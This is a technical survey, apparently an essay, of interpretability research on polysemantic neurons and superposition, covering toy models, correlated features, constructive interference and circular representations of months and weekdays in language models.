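No training example contains more than one active feature. A commenter on the post guessed that the result was "very sensitive" to this. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features occurred independently, as in the 2022 model, and would probably fall to zero if features were frequent enough and training long enough. The concern is reasonable, since an antipodal pair fails whenever both features are active. A co-author of the post replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur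 together in practice, so the winner-take-all dynamic should usually dominate, but agreed that someone should test it.

The effect of co-occurrence in this model also depends on when it acts. Suppose that two features already share a neuron, with weights 1 and −1, and that one of them acquires a tiny weight ε on an unused neuron. The error on inputs containing both features falls only in proportion to ε², while the L1 penalty rises in proportion to ε, so training reverses the change. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while their weights are still spread out, and it exerts little force if they seldom occur together. (In sparse autoencoders co-occurrence seems to have the opposite effect, since *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes mixed dictionary elements to it.)

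The closest thing to a test of this objection predates it. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks on 512 features, each independently active on one input in 64, so an average input contained eight active features. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features from these using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, usually with 1,024 neurons. To measure how specialised a neuron was, they activated each feature separately and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted neurons that scored above 0.999 as monosemantic.

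Networks that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one such neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Polysemantic neurons can therefore persist when features co-occur, even in a layer with two neurons per feature.

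This does not refute the commenter's prediction. The compressed input makes the task harder than the post's, because the neurons have to separate overlapping features as well as store them. When Jermyn and colleagues made features more frequent, the networks became more polysemantic, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained once an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. They attribute the change to compressed sensing, because the features can no longer be recovered exactly at that density. A version of the post's model with independently occurring features would be a cleaner test.

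### Steering training towards single-meaning neurons

Jermyn and colleagues noticed that monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. Negative biases filter out weak interference, as the offsets b do in the 2022 model. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. At first no neuron responded to anything, so there was no gradient to learn from, and they added a small decay that slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

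An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well. This is compatible with the results of Lecomte and colleagues, whose polysemantic neurons appeared under the same kind of penalty, because an L1 penalty reduces the number of neurons per feature but does not ensure that different features end up on different neurons. In the post's model, features would be spread across all the neurons without the penalty, so adding it turns a layer of thoroughly mixed neurons into one of mostly specialised neurons with some collisions.

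Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that responded to most features. There were 65 with 64 input dimensions, 33 with 32, and 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that together these neurons compute a linear function of the input, which adjusts the network's confidence in its output. They appeared at every learning rate, although the layer had enough neurons to avoid them, so they were not accidents. They are polysemantic because the function they compute depends on many features at once.

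Jermyn and colleagues still leaned towards the capacity explanation, though they said they held this view weakly. With more than 512 neurons, their more monosemantic networks had slightly lower losses than the others, but with 256 to 512 neurons their losses were slightly higher. The method was also less reliable on the harder task of computing absolute values, where it needed a higher learning rate or a slower decay.

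Training may find polysemantic solutions so easily because there are so many of them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines a network trained to compute eight logical clauses with 16 neurons in its first layer. That is enough for each clause to have its own neuron, but the trained network used overlapping groups of neurons instead. The paper points out that overlapping encodings far outnumber separate ones, so training probably has many more local minima with polysemantic neurons. If each of the eight clauses picked two of the 16 neurons at random, only about one arrangement in 526,000 would have no overlap. Training does not pick arrangements at random, as the learning rate experiments show, but this is a large imbalance for it to overcome.

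### Orthogonal features that do not line up with neurons

The rotated code that Scherlis and colleagues describe produces polysemantic neurons even though the feature directions are orthogonal. Let these directions be w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), which are the neuron axes rotated by 45°. The first neuron computes 0.71(f₁ − f₂), so the features move it in opposite directions. The second computes 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so it responds equally to both. Since w₁·w₂ = 0, projecting the hidden state onto w₁ still gives f₁ exactly.

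Applying a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, as a ReLU layer does, gives the network some incentive to align features with neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this incentive is weak when features are sparse. Misalignment does harm mainly when two features are active together, and if that is rare, other influences such as regularization or gradient noise may outweigh the incentive.

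The post gives another example that involves computation. A natural way for a ReLU layer to approximate the product of two numbers is to use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with some neurons approximating each square. A researcher who varies x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features and that the researcher has chosen the wrong ones. A commenter on the post makes a similar point with a neuron that tracks entropy. To someone who has never studied thermodynamics, it would seem to respond to two unrelated things, warmth and the mixing of gases.

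Because of these cases, Shi and colleagues, following Prieto and colleagues, define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. Under their definition, features are in superposition if their directions have nonzero dot products and a single decoder can recover each of them to a chosen accuracy. A rotated code does not meet this definition, even if its neurons look polysemantic. A benign collision does, because its two features point in opposite directions and the decoder recovers both. Since features can overlap in this way even when the layer has a neuron for each one, Shi and colleagues also measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. Only a value above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

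A single neuron's responses do not reveal the angles between feature directions or the number of features. Intervening on the neuron provides some further evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, counts a neuron as polysemantic only if interventions on its activations affect behaviour connected with both concepts, which excludes responses that the rest of the network does not use. Neurons in a rotated code or a benign collision could still pass this test. *Incidental polysemanticity* lists as an open question whether incidental and necessary polysemanticity can be distinguished by looking only at a finished network.

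None of this makes capacity pressure unlikely in large models. If a language model has many times more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features regardless of the training dynamics. Even *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of polysemantic neurons in practice, and it gives no concrete example of another cause in a real model.

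### Neurons that respond to a word

Some neurons may look polysemantic because researchers count meanings where the model is tracking words. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers, a standard measure may record two unrelated concepts, but the neuron could simply be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this on nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They used 407 words with at least two distinct senses, taken from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They compared neuron activations at the target word across four kinds of sentence pair:

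| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. The ratio is positive when word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

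Some of this similarity is expected, because the same word enters a model as the same vector. Ait Hou and Hwa controlled for this by also computing the ratio on the input vectors. In every left-to-right language model for which they report the comparison, the ratio was only slightly higher at the first layer than at the input (0.735 against 0.713 in GPT-2). By GPT-2's second layer, it had dropped below the input value. The models seem to inherit most of the similarity from the input and then gradually remove it.

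The experiments on individual neurons are more informative. Fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 clearly distinguished the two senses of a word. A simple classifier using only these neurons identified the correct sense 91% of the time, while one using neurons that did not distinguish the senses was correct 42% of the time, close to chance. Both classifiers identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Replacing the activations of the sense-specific neurons with their averages also affected sentences using the word in one sense much more than sentences using it in the other, although the effects were small.

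The share of polysemantic neurons that word form explains depends on the measure. Among neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word form, but this figure covers only words with several senses. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. They consider this a conservative lower bound because the correction uses only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. Most of the neurons were still flagged, and Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that genuine superposition exists.

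They also found that 18–36% of the sparse autoencoder elements active on these words responded about equally to both senses, and that a dictionary four times larger made little difference. An element that detects "bank" in any sense still has a single meaning, so this is a problem only for researchers who want elements to correspond to concepts. One element in a GPT-2 dictionary responded about equally to the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They take this as a sign that it encodes word form, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be detecting any particular word.

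## Toy models trained on correlated features

The toy models described so far draw their features independently or activate them one at a time. In real text, several features are active at once, and they are correlated. A paragraph that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a recipe rarely mentions a court ruling. The harm from overlap between two feature directions depends on how often the features occur together, and for some features the overlap is useful.

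### Pairs that always or never occur together

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a few small networks on data with correlated features. The features in a correlated pair were always active on the same inputs, although their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated pair, at most one feature was active at a time. With two pairs and two hidden dimensions, the four features had to share axes, and the correlations determined which ones shared. Training put correlated features at right angles and anticorrelated features in opposite directions, which keeps two active features in the same pair from cancelling.

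Six features in three correlated pairs cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Their directions instead formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other, which does not happen with six independent features. Neighbouring directions are 60° apart, so each feature slightly raises the readout of its partner. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two bundles of ten correlated features, each bundle formed its own nearly orthogonal set, so features overlapped mainly with members of the other bundle.

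The hexagon lasted only while the features were rare. When each feature was active on more than about 5% of inputs, one pair collapsed onto a single direction. A second pair collapsed at around 15%, and the third had collapsed by about 25%. The network represents a collapsed pair by its first principal component, so it can recover the average strength of the two features but not their difference. Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies, with superposition suited to sparse features and principal component analysis to correlated ones.

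### Interference that repeats the signal

Prieto and colleagues developed this hint into an account of when interference helps. As in the 2022 model, the readout of feature i before the ReLU and the offset is

f̂ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ, where Iᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

Consider two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1, in a network with one hidden dimension. If they point in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], the hidden state is always 0 and the network loses both. If they point the same way, with W = [0.71, 0.71], the readout of the first feature is ½f₁ + ½f₂. Since f₂ = f₁, this equals f₁ exactly. Half of the reconstruction is the feature's own signal and the other half is interference from its partner. (The features in the 2022 pairs had different strengths, which is why merging them lost information.)

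The general case starts from a network without a ReLU, which does best by keeping the top m principal components. WᵀW is then the matrix that projects the data onto them. Call the reconstruction error εᵢ = fᵢ − f̂ᵢ. Rearranging the readout gives

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ − εᵢ

If the data vary along no more than m directions, the projection leaves every input unchanged and the error is zero. The interference is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, a fixed fraction of the signal, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. Real data vary along more than m directions, but often only slightly along most of them. In that case, the interference is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ minus the feature's reconstruction error. The average squared errors of all the features add up to the variance along the discarded components.

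Twelve months arranged in a circle show how large that fraction can be. Number the months 0 to 11, and suppose that an input centred on month t gives month k the value cos(2π(k − t)/12). Negative values mean that a month is mentioned less than average. All these inputs lie in a plane, so two hidden dimensions are enough. The projection onto this plane has entries

wᵢ·wⱼ = (1/6) cos(2π(i − j)/12)

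For an input centred on January, the readout of January is made up as follows:

| Month | Value in the input | Overlap with January | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| February, December | 0.87 | 0.144 | 0.125 each |
| March, November | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.042 each |
| April, October | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May, September | −0.5 | −0.083 | 0.042 each |
| June, August | −0.87 | −0.144 | 0.125 each |
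| July | −1 | −0.167 | 0.167 |

The contributions add up to 1, with 1/6 from January and 5/6 from the other months. July contributes as much as January because its absence is equally good evidence of the season. Shi and colleagues show that if the features were instead uncorrelated and equally variable, any linear readout would lose at least d − m features' worth of variance, which is ten of the twelve here.

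The code works only on inputs that follow the pattern. An input that mentioned only January would give a readout of 0.17 for January and 0.14 for February, and these values are too close to distinguish the two months reliably.

### Weight decay and the size of the bottleneck

Constructive interference also needs much smaller weights. To store a feature and filter out interference with the ReLU, a network needs ‖wᵢ‖² close to 1, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features it represents. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to exactly m, which is 2 instead of 12 in the month example. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, therefore favours the projection, especially when m is much smaller than d. This advantage matters only if the projection also reconstructs the data well, which depends on the correlations.

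Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of bottleneck size using artificial data about months. Each sample has a random season, and each of the 12 months appears with a probability that depends on its distance from that season. With their default settings, the month at the season's centre appears about 95% of the time and the opposite month about 0.1% of the time, and an average sample contains about four months. They trained networks with and without a ReLU at each hidden size up to 12.

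The linear network always learned the top m principal components. When m was small, the ReLU network matched it and arranged the months in a circle. From m = 6 to m = 10, the ReLU network used antipodal pairs of anticorrelated months instead. It probably switched at six because six dimensions are enough to give each pair of opposite months its own axis. A pair fails only when both months are present, which happens in about 0.5% of samples, whereas a linear network with six dimensions must discard half the components. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own direction and the months no longer formed a circle. Networks trained on features arranged in a figure of eight or on a sphere also resembled the linear solution at two and three dimensions, but larger ones departed from it.

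### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset called Bag-of-Words Superposition from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which of these words occur in 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs). The features are therefore known in advance, as in the 2022 toy model, but their frequencies and correlations come from real text.

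The training set had about 1.6 million samples and the validation set had 180,000. Every run of 20 consecutive records is a sample, so neighbouring samples share 19 records, which may inflate the validation scores. The main results also appeared on OpenWebText, a second collection whose blocks did not overlap.

The network was the 2022 autoencoder, with tied weights and a ReLU on the output. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups of words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. They appeared even among words that the network reconstructed poorly, so a word's direction can fall in the right cluster before the network can distinguish that word from its neighbours.

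January occurs in the same blocks as February and December more often than it does with August. Prieto and colleagues computed the principal components of the 12 month columns in the raw data, without training a network, and the months already formed a ring in the first two. The directions learned by a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions formed the same ring. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "Christmas" was close to "December".

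Prieto and colleagues use the term **linear superposition** for features whose directions overlap but which a linear decoder can still recover to a chosen accuracy. The month features qualify, since no two of their directions were orthogonal and a decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of their variance. Some overlap is expected in any case, because directions learned by training are almost never at exactly 90°. The ring that the months form is better evidence that the overlaps follow the data.

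More direct evidence that interference helps comes from comparing how well a word is reconstructed in context and when it is the only word in the input. If interference were only noise, the word would be reconstructed best alone. The readout for "Christmas" was 0.2 when the word was alone and closer to 1 in most real contexts, with words like "December" and "Day" helping to raise it. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing the word. The months together contribute almost nothing to "Christmas" because their effects cancel.

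"Beatles" and the surnames of the band members are a more extreme case. The network recovered over half of their variance in validation data, but almost none when each word appeared alone, because it had learned to infer the word from the words around it. The ReLU, combined with a negative offset, stops the network from outputting "Beatles" whenever related words occur, but this also makes the network miss the word in an unusual context. Constructive interference and filtering can therefore work together on a single feature.

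In a network with 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 needed filtering by the nonlinearity. More than half of the vocabulary fell below the threshold. Frequency also affects when a group of words loses its structure. As the hidden layer grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, were still arranged in order.

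Longer text blocks contain more words, and those words follow fewer underlying patterns, so a linear decoder can recover more of what the ReLU network reconstructs. The choice of 20 records therefore favours constructive interference. It is unclear which block size, if any, corresponds to the context a language model uses.

Unlike language models, these networks also copy their input instead of predicting the next word, ignore word order, have a single hidden layer, and use the same weights for reading and writing. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to report which words had appeared so far in a text. It developed similar clusters and a month circle, though its task was still a form of copying. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when constructive interference dominates.

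Each feature in this dataset is one-dimensional, since it is the presence of a single word, yet the months still form a circle. A circle among the principal components therefore does not prove that a network has a two-dimensional feature for the time of year.

### Why co-occurrence produces circles

Several groups have since derived the circle mathematically from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Training approximately reproduces the table

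M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

through the dot products between word vectors. An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often. An embedding with fewer dimensions than the table needs keeps the components with the largest eigenvalues.

The main assumption is the symmetry mentioned earlier, in which M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j for words in a group such as the months. The components of such a table, which are sines and cosines, come in pairs with the same frequency. Each pair traces a circle, once around for the slowest frequency, twice for the next, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with distance, which gives the radius of the nth circle as

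aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

up to a common factor. Here σ is the distance over which the association fades, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. If σ is 0.5, so that the association drops to about a third over three months, the second circle has a little over half the radius of the first. A plot of the top two components therefore shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear in the next ones. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. The predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and Karkada and colleagues report good agreement with larger language models as well.

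The circle does not depend on how often months are mentioned together, although the theory seems to. Karkada and colleagues used a vocabulary of 25,000 words, set all the month–month entries in the table to zero, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months, excluding "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings closely matched the erased entries.

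The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose that word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and that its frequency at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g peaks at zero. If words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

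where K is the average over the year of the product of two copies of g, one shifted by the difference tᵢ − tⱼ. The symmetry now follows from the model. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes them. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were no help.

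Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. For the months of the year, in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, an average that depends only on the distance between months explained 87% of the variation in the raw table. The predicted positions matched the first four principal components of the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

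They also tested chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning every chord upside down, leaves the co-occurrence table nearly unchanged. From this they predicted that major and minor chords would lie on interleaved circles, and the embeddings matched this with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, where the symmetry is rotation in three dimensions, the theory predicts a sphere. Embeddings trained on four astronomy books matched this less closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, which is within the range the theory predicts for so little text. Predicting a different shape for a different symmetry tests the theory more strongly than predicting another set of circles would have.

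Autoencoders and embeddings treat correlated features differently when they have enough dimensions. In the twelve-month experiment, an autoencoder with 12 dimensions separated the months, and the circle disappeared. An embedding with as many dimensions as the table needs reproduces the table exactly, including the circle. This is because their training objectives differ. An autoencoder has to recover each word, so it does better by removing overlap between words when it has the dimensions to do so. An embedding has to reproduce the associations between words, so the overlap is part of its target. Predicting the next word is arguably more like the embedding's task, since months that appear in similar contexts need similar predictions. If so, circles in language models would not by themselves indicate a shortage of dimensions.

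### Circles without correlations

Co-occurrence cannot explain all circular representations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after dividing by 113. Each pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, so no two numbers are correlated, but the network's learned representations of the numbers still formed circles.

Circular arrangements of features can be explained by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A **presence-coding** feature represents whether something is present, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A **value-coding** feature represents a quantity, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, which a linear readout can recover as a number. Two value-coding features for the sine and cosine of the same angle produce a circle when plotted against each other, even if their directions are orthogonal.

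In a second experiment, the network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to predict the compass direction from one to the other, out of eight options. The easiest way to do this is to store the cities' coordinates and subtract them. A linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

To check that the networks used these values, Prieto and colleagues removed different parts of the representations:

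| Condition | Accuracy on map directions | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions make up less than a tenth of the dimensions but carry most of the performance.

Value-coding features are harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis than the month circle in the word counts. Under Olah's intensity-as-scaling condition, a longer vector means the same thing is more strongly present. But doubling a stored cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

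Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This works well in their toy settings but could go wrong with real text. In the erased month table, the months still form a circle through their correlations with other seasonal words, even though their direct co-occurrences are missing. The test would therefore need to include correlations with the whole vocabulary. A circle can also have both origins. For example, a language model might learn a circle of months from correlations in its training text and then use it to work out which month comes five months after November.

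### The same arrangement in different networks

When features are independent and equally important, it does not matter which ones a network places opposite each other, so networks that start from different random weights should arrive at different arrangements. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured how much correlations reduce this freedom.

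Their networks received evidence for k classes, compressed it into m dimensions and had to name the class with the most evidence. The inputs were uncorrelated, correlated in pairs, or correlated globally. In the global case, each sample had a random phase, and classes next to each other on a circle tended to be active together. For each setting they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs. To score the similarity of a pair, they listed the cosines between class directions in each network and computed the correlation between the two lists. The score depends on which classes are close to each other, so two networks that both arrange classes in a pentagon, but in different orders, do not count as the same.

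| Classes, dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30, 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90, 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Pairing determines only the angle between two partners, whereas a global pattern determines the order of all the classes around the circle.

Stevinson and colleagues explain the arrangements by interference avoidance, not constructive interference. The paired classes ended up at right angles, as the correlated pairs in the 2022 experiments did when there were enough dimensions. This fits their task, because a network gains nothing from mixing two active classes when it has to decide which has more evidence, but it can use one to support the other when it has to reconstruct both. Correlations constrain the geometry in both tasks, but the task determines whether correlated features move together or apart.

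Image classifiers gave similar results. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on four image datasets with five random seeds each, and the pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. "Cat" and "dog", for example, had similar directions. They did not control the correlations in these datasets, so attributing the overlaps to shared visual features is an interpretation, though a natural one.

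Repeatable groupings make polysemantic neurons harder to detect. If networks grouped features at random, researchers could find these neurons by training several networks and looking for groupings that change. Elhage and colleagues considered this idea in 2022 and pointed out that correlations would undermine it. A grouping that recurs in every network may reflect a real relationship between its features, or it may recur only because the features rarely occur together and so can share a dimension with little interference.

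### Structural and incidental interference

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, name these two cases. Incidental interference occurs when unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share dimensions to save space. (Incidental polysemanticity is different, because it arises when there is no need to save space.) Structural interference occurs when features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Researchers would want to undo incidental interference and preserve structural interference.

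Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. A method that returns five separate directions loses the fact that they form two groups. To recover the groups, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix

F = WWᵀ

which they call the frame operator. Unlike WᵀW, the table of dot products between features, it does not change when someone lists the features in a different order. Its eigenspaces, the subspaces that it stretches by a single factor, correspond to the groups here. The factor is 3/2 for the triangle's plane and 2 for the axis. For vectors of length 1, the inverse of the factor is the share of a dimension that each feature gets, 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair, as in the 2022 model.

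Ivanov and colleagues then measure how each feature's squared length is divided among the eigenspaces, and call a feature localized if all of its squared length lies in one eigenspace. They prove that if the features' shares of dimensions add up to m, the maximum, every feature is localized. In 3,200 runs of the 2022 toy model, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total was close to the maximum, with slight shortfalls when features were very sparse. Ivanov and colleagues have verified this condition only in toy models.

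The method describes only geometry, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of interference without further evidence. The features in the 3,200 runs were unrelated by construction, so all the interference was incidental, but a triangle of unrelated features has the same eigenvalue of 3/2 as rock, paper and scissors. An eigenspace also does not always correspond to a single group of features. Two triangles in perpendicular planes both have the eigenvalue 3/2, so all six features share one four-dimensional eigenspace even though the triangles do not interact.

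The frame operator F is least informative where constructive interference is strongest. When a linear network projects its data onto the top m principal components, F is the identity matrix, whose only eigenvalue is 1. Every feature is localized in the same eigenspace, the whole hidden layer, so F does not distinguish a ring of months from any other set of words. One has to look at the dot products between the months to find the ring, and at the text to explain it.

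## Circles and curves observed in trained language models

Computing the frame operator requires the feature directions, which are unknown in a language model. Researchers have to start from the activations, each of which is a sum of many features. They must separate one feature from the others before they can see whether it traces a circle.

### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for this. Two dictionary elements could span a circle's plane, but most points would then need both of them, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many elements spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Since neighbouring elements point in similar directions, grouping elements by direction should collect the whole circle. The search had four steps:

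1. Cluster the dictionary elements by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. Run the autoencoder on a large set of activations and rebuild each one from a single cluster, setting all other elements to zero. Skip activations on which no element of the cluster is active.
3. Compute the principal components of the rebuilt points, and project the points onto components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
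4. Inspect these projections by eye, or score each one with the separability and ε-mixture indices and average the scores.

The method almost exactly recovered two circles in perpendicular planes from artificial data. Engels and colleagues then applied it to the smallest GPT-2 model, where they divided about 25,000 dictionary elements from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500. The dictionary for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 elements, too many for the same clustering algorithm. So they linked each element to its two nearest neighbours, cut the links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000.

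Researchers found circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The Mistral circles contained related words in sensible places, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

Engels and colleagues found the GPT-2 circles by eye, then used the two indices to check whether an automatic search would have found them. They ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. They also ranked the clusters by each index separately and gave each cluster the better of its two ranks.

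| GPT-2 cluster | Rank by product | Rank by better position |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years | 15 | 12 |

The second method penalises clusters that do fairly well on both indices but very well on neither. At most 2r clusters can be in the top r on at least one index, so the months cluster, ranked 105th, must have been outside the top 52 on both. A researcher who checked only the first 100 clusters would have found it with the first method and missed it with the second.

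The first component usually tracks intensity, so each circle is the cross-section of a cone. The cone looks like a wedge when plotted on the first two components, so a search limited to that plane would probably have missed the circles.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues tested whether the gaps in the weekday heptagon represent intermediate times. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day, then projected the layer 30 activations onto the top two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. The early phrases moved towards the previous day and the late phrases towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The evidence consists of plots, with no comparison to phrases unrelated to time.

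In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether position on the ring of weekdays encodes time continuously, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They combined 22 clock times with each day in the sentence "It was {time} on {day}" and read the activation at the day's name. Changing the time shifted the activation around the ring in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but never by more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the encoding were continuous, a time near midnight should lie almost halfway to the next day, about 25° away. Phrases such as "very rainy", which don't describe a time, produced shifts of similar size. The model represents the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

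Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps represent uncertainty between two days. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day. As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved inwards along the line from the centre to one of the two days, instead of around the ring. Activations for an even split were on average 21–27% closer to the centre than those for full certainty. This fits the cone and Olah's condition that a weaker feature has a shorter vector in the same direction.

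The activations for the seven days of the week form separate clusters around a ring once the effect of the preceding text is removed. In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a day's name, the activations for each day were scattered over a distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days, so they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text shifts the activations for all seven days together and hardly rotates them.

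This weakens the main evidence that the weekday circle is one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones packed into a plane. The word statistics described earlier can explain the order of the days without any continuous variable. The retest does not rule out that other words use the gaps, as "weekend" does in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they have not tested continuous properties such as colour.

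### Helices, fractals and a sphere

An earlier example, in GPT-2, can be seen without an autoencoder. The model has a learned vector for each input position, and Adam Yedidia found in 2023 that these vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Engels and colleagues consider this a weaker case than theirs because the vectors are a separate table of parameters and do not represent anything about the meaning of the text.

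According to the summary in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 fits the representations of whole numbers in three mid-sized language models. The numbers 17 and 27, for example, have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 but different positions on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a shape with specified periods, so they were testing a hypothesis rather than doing an open-ended search.

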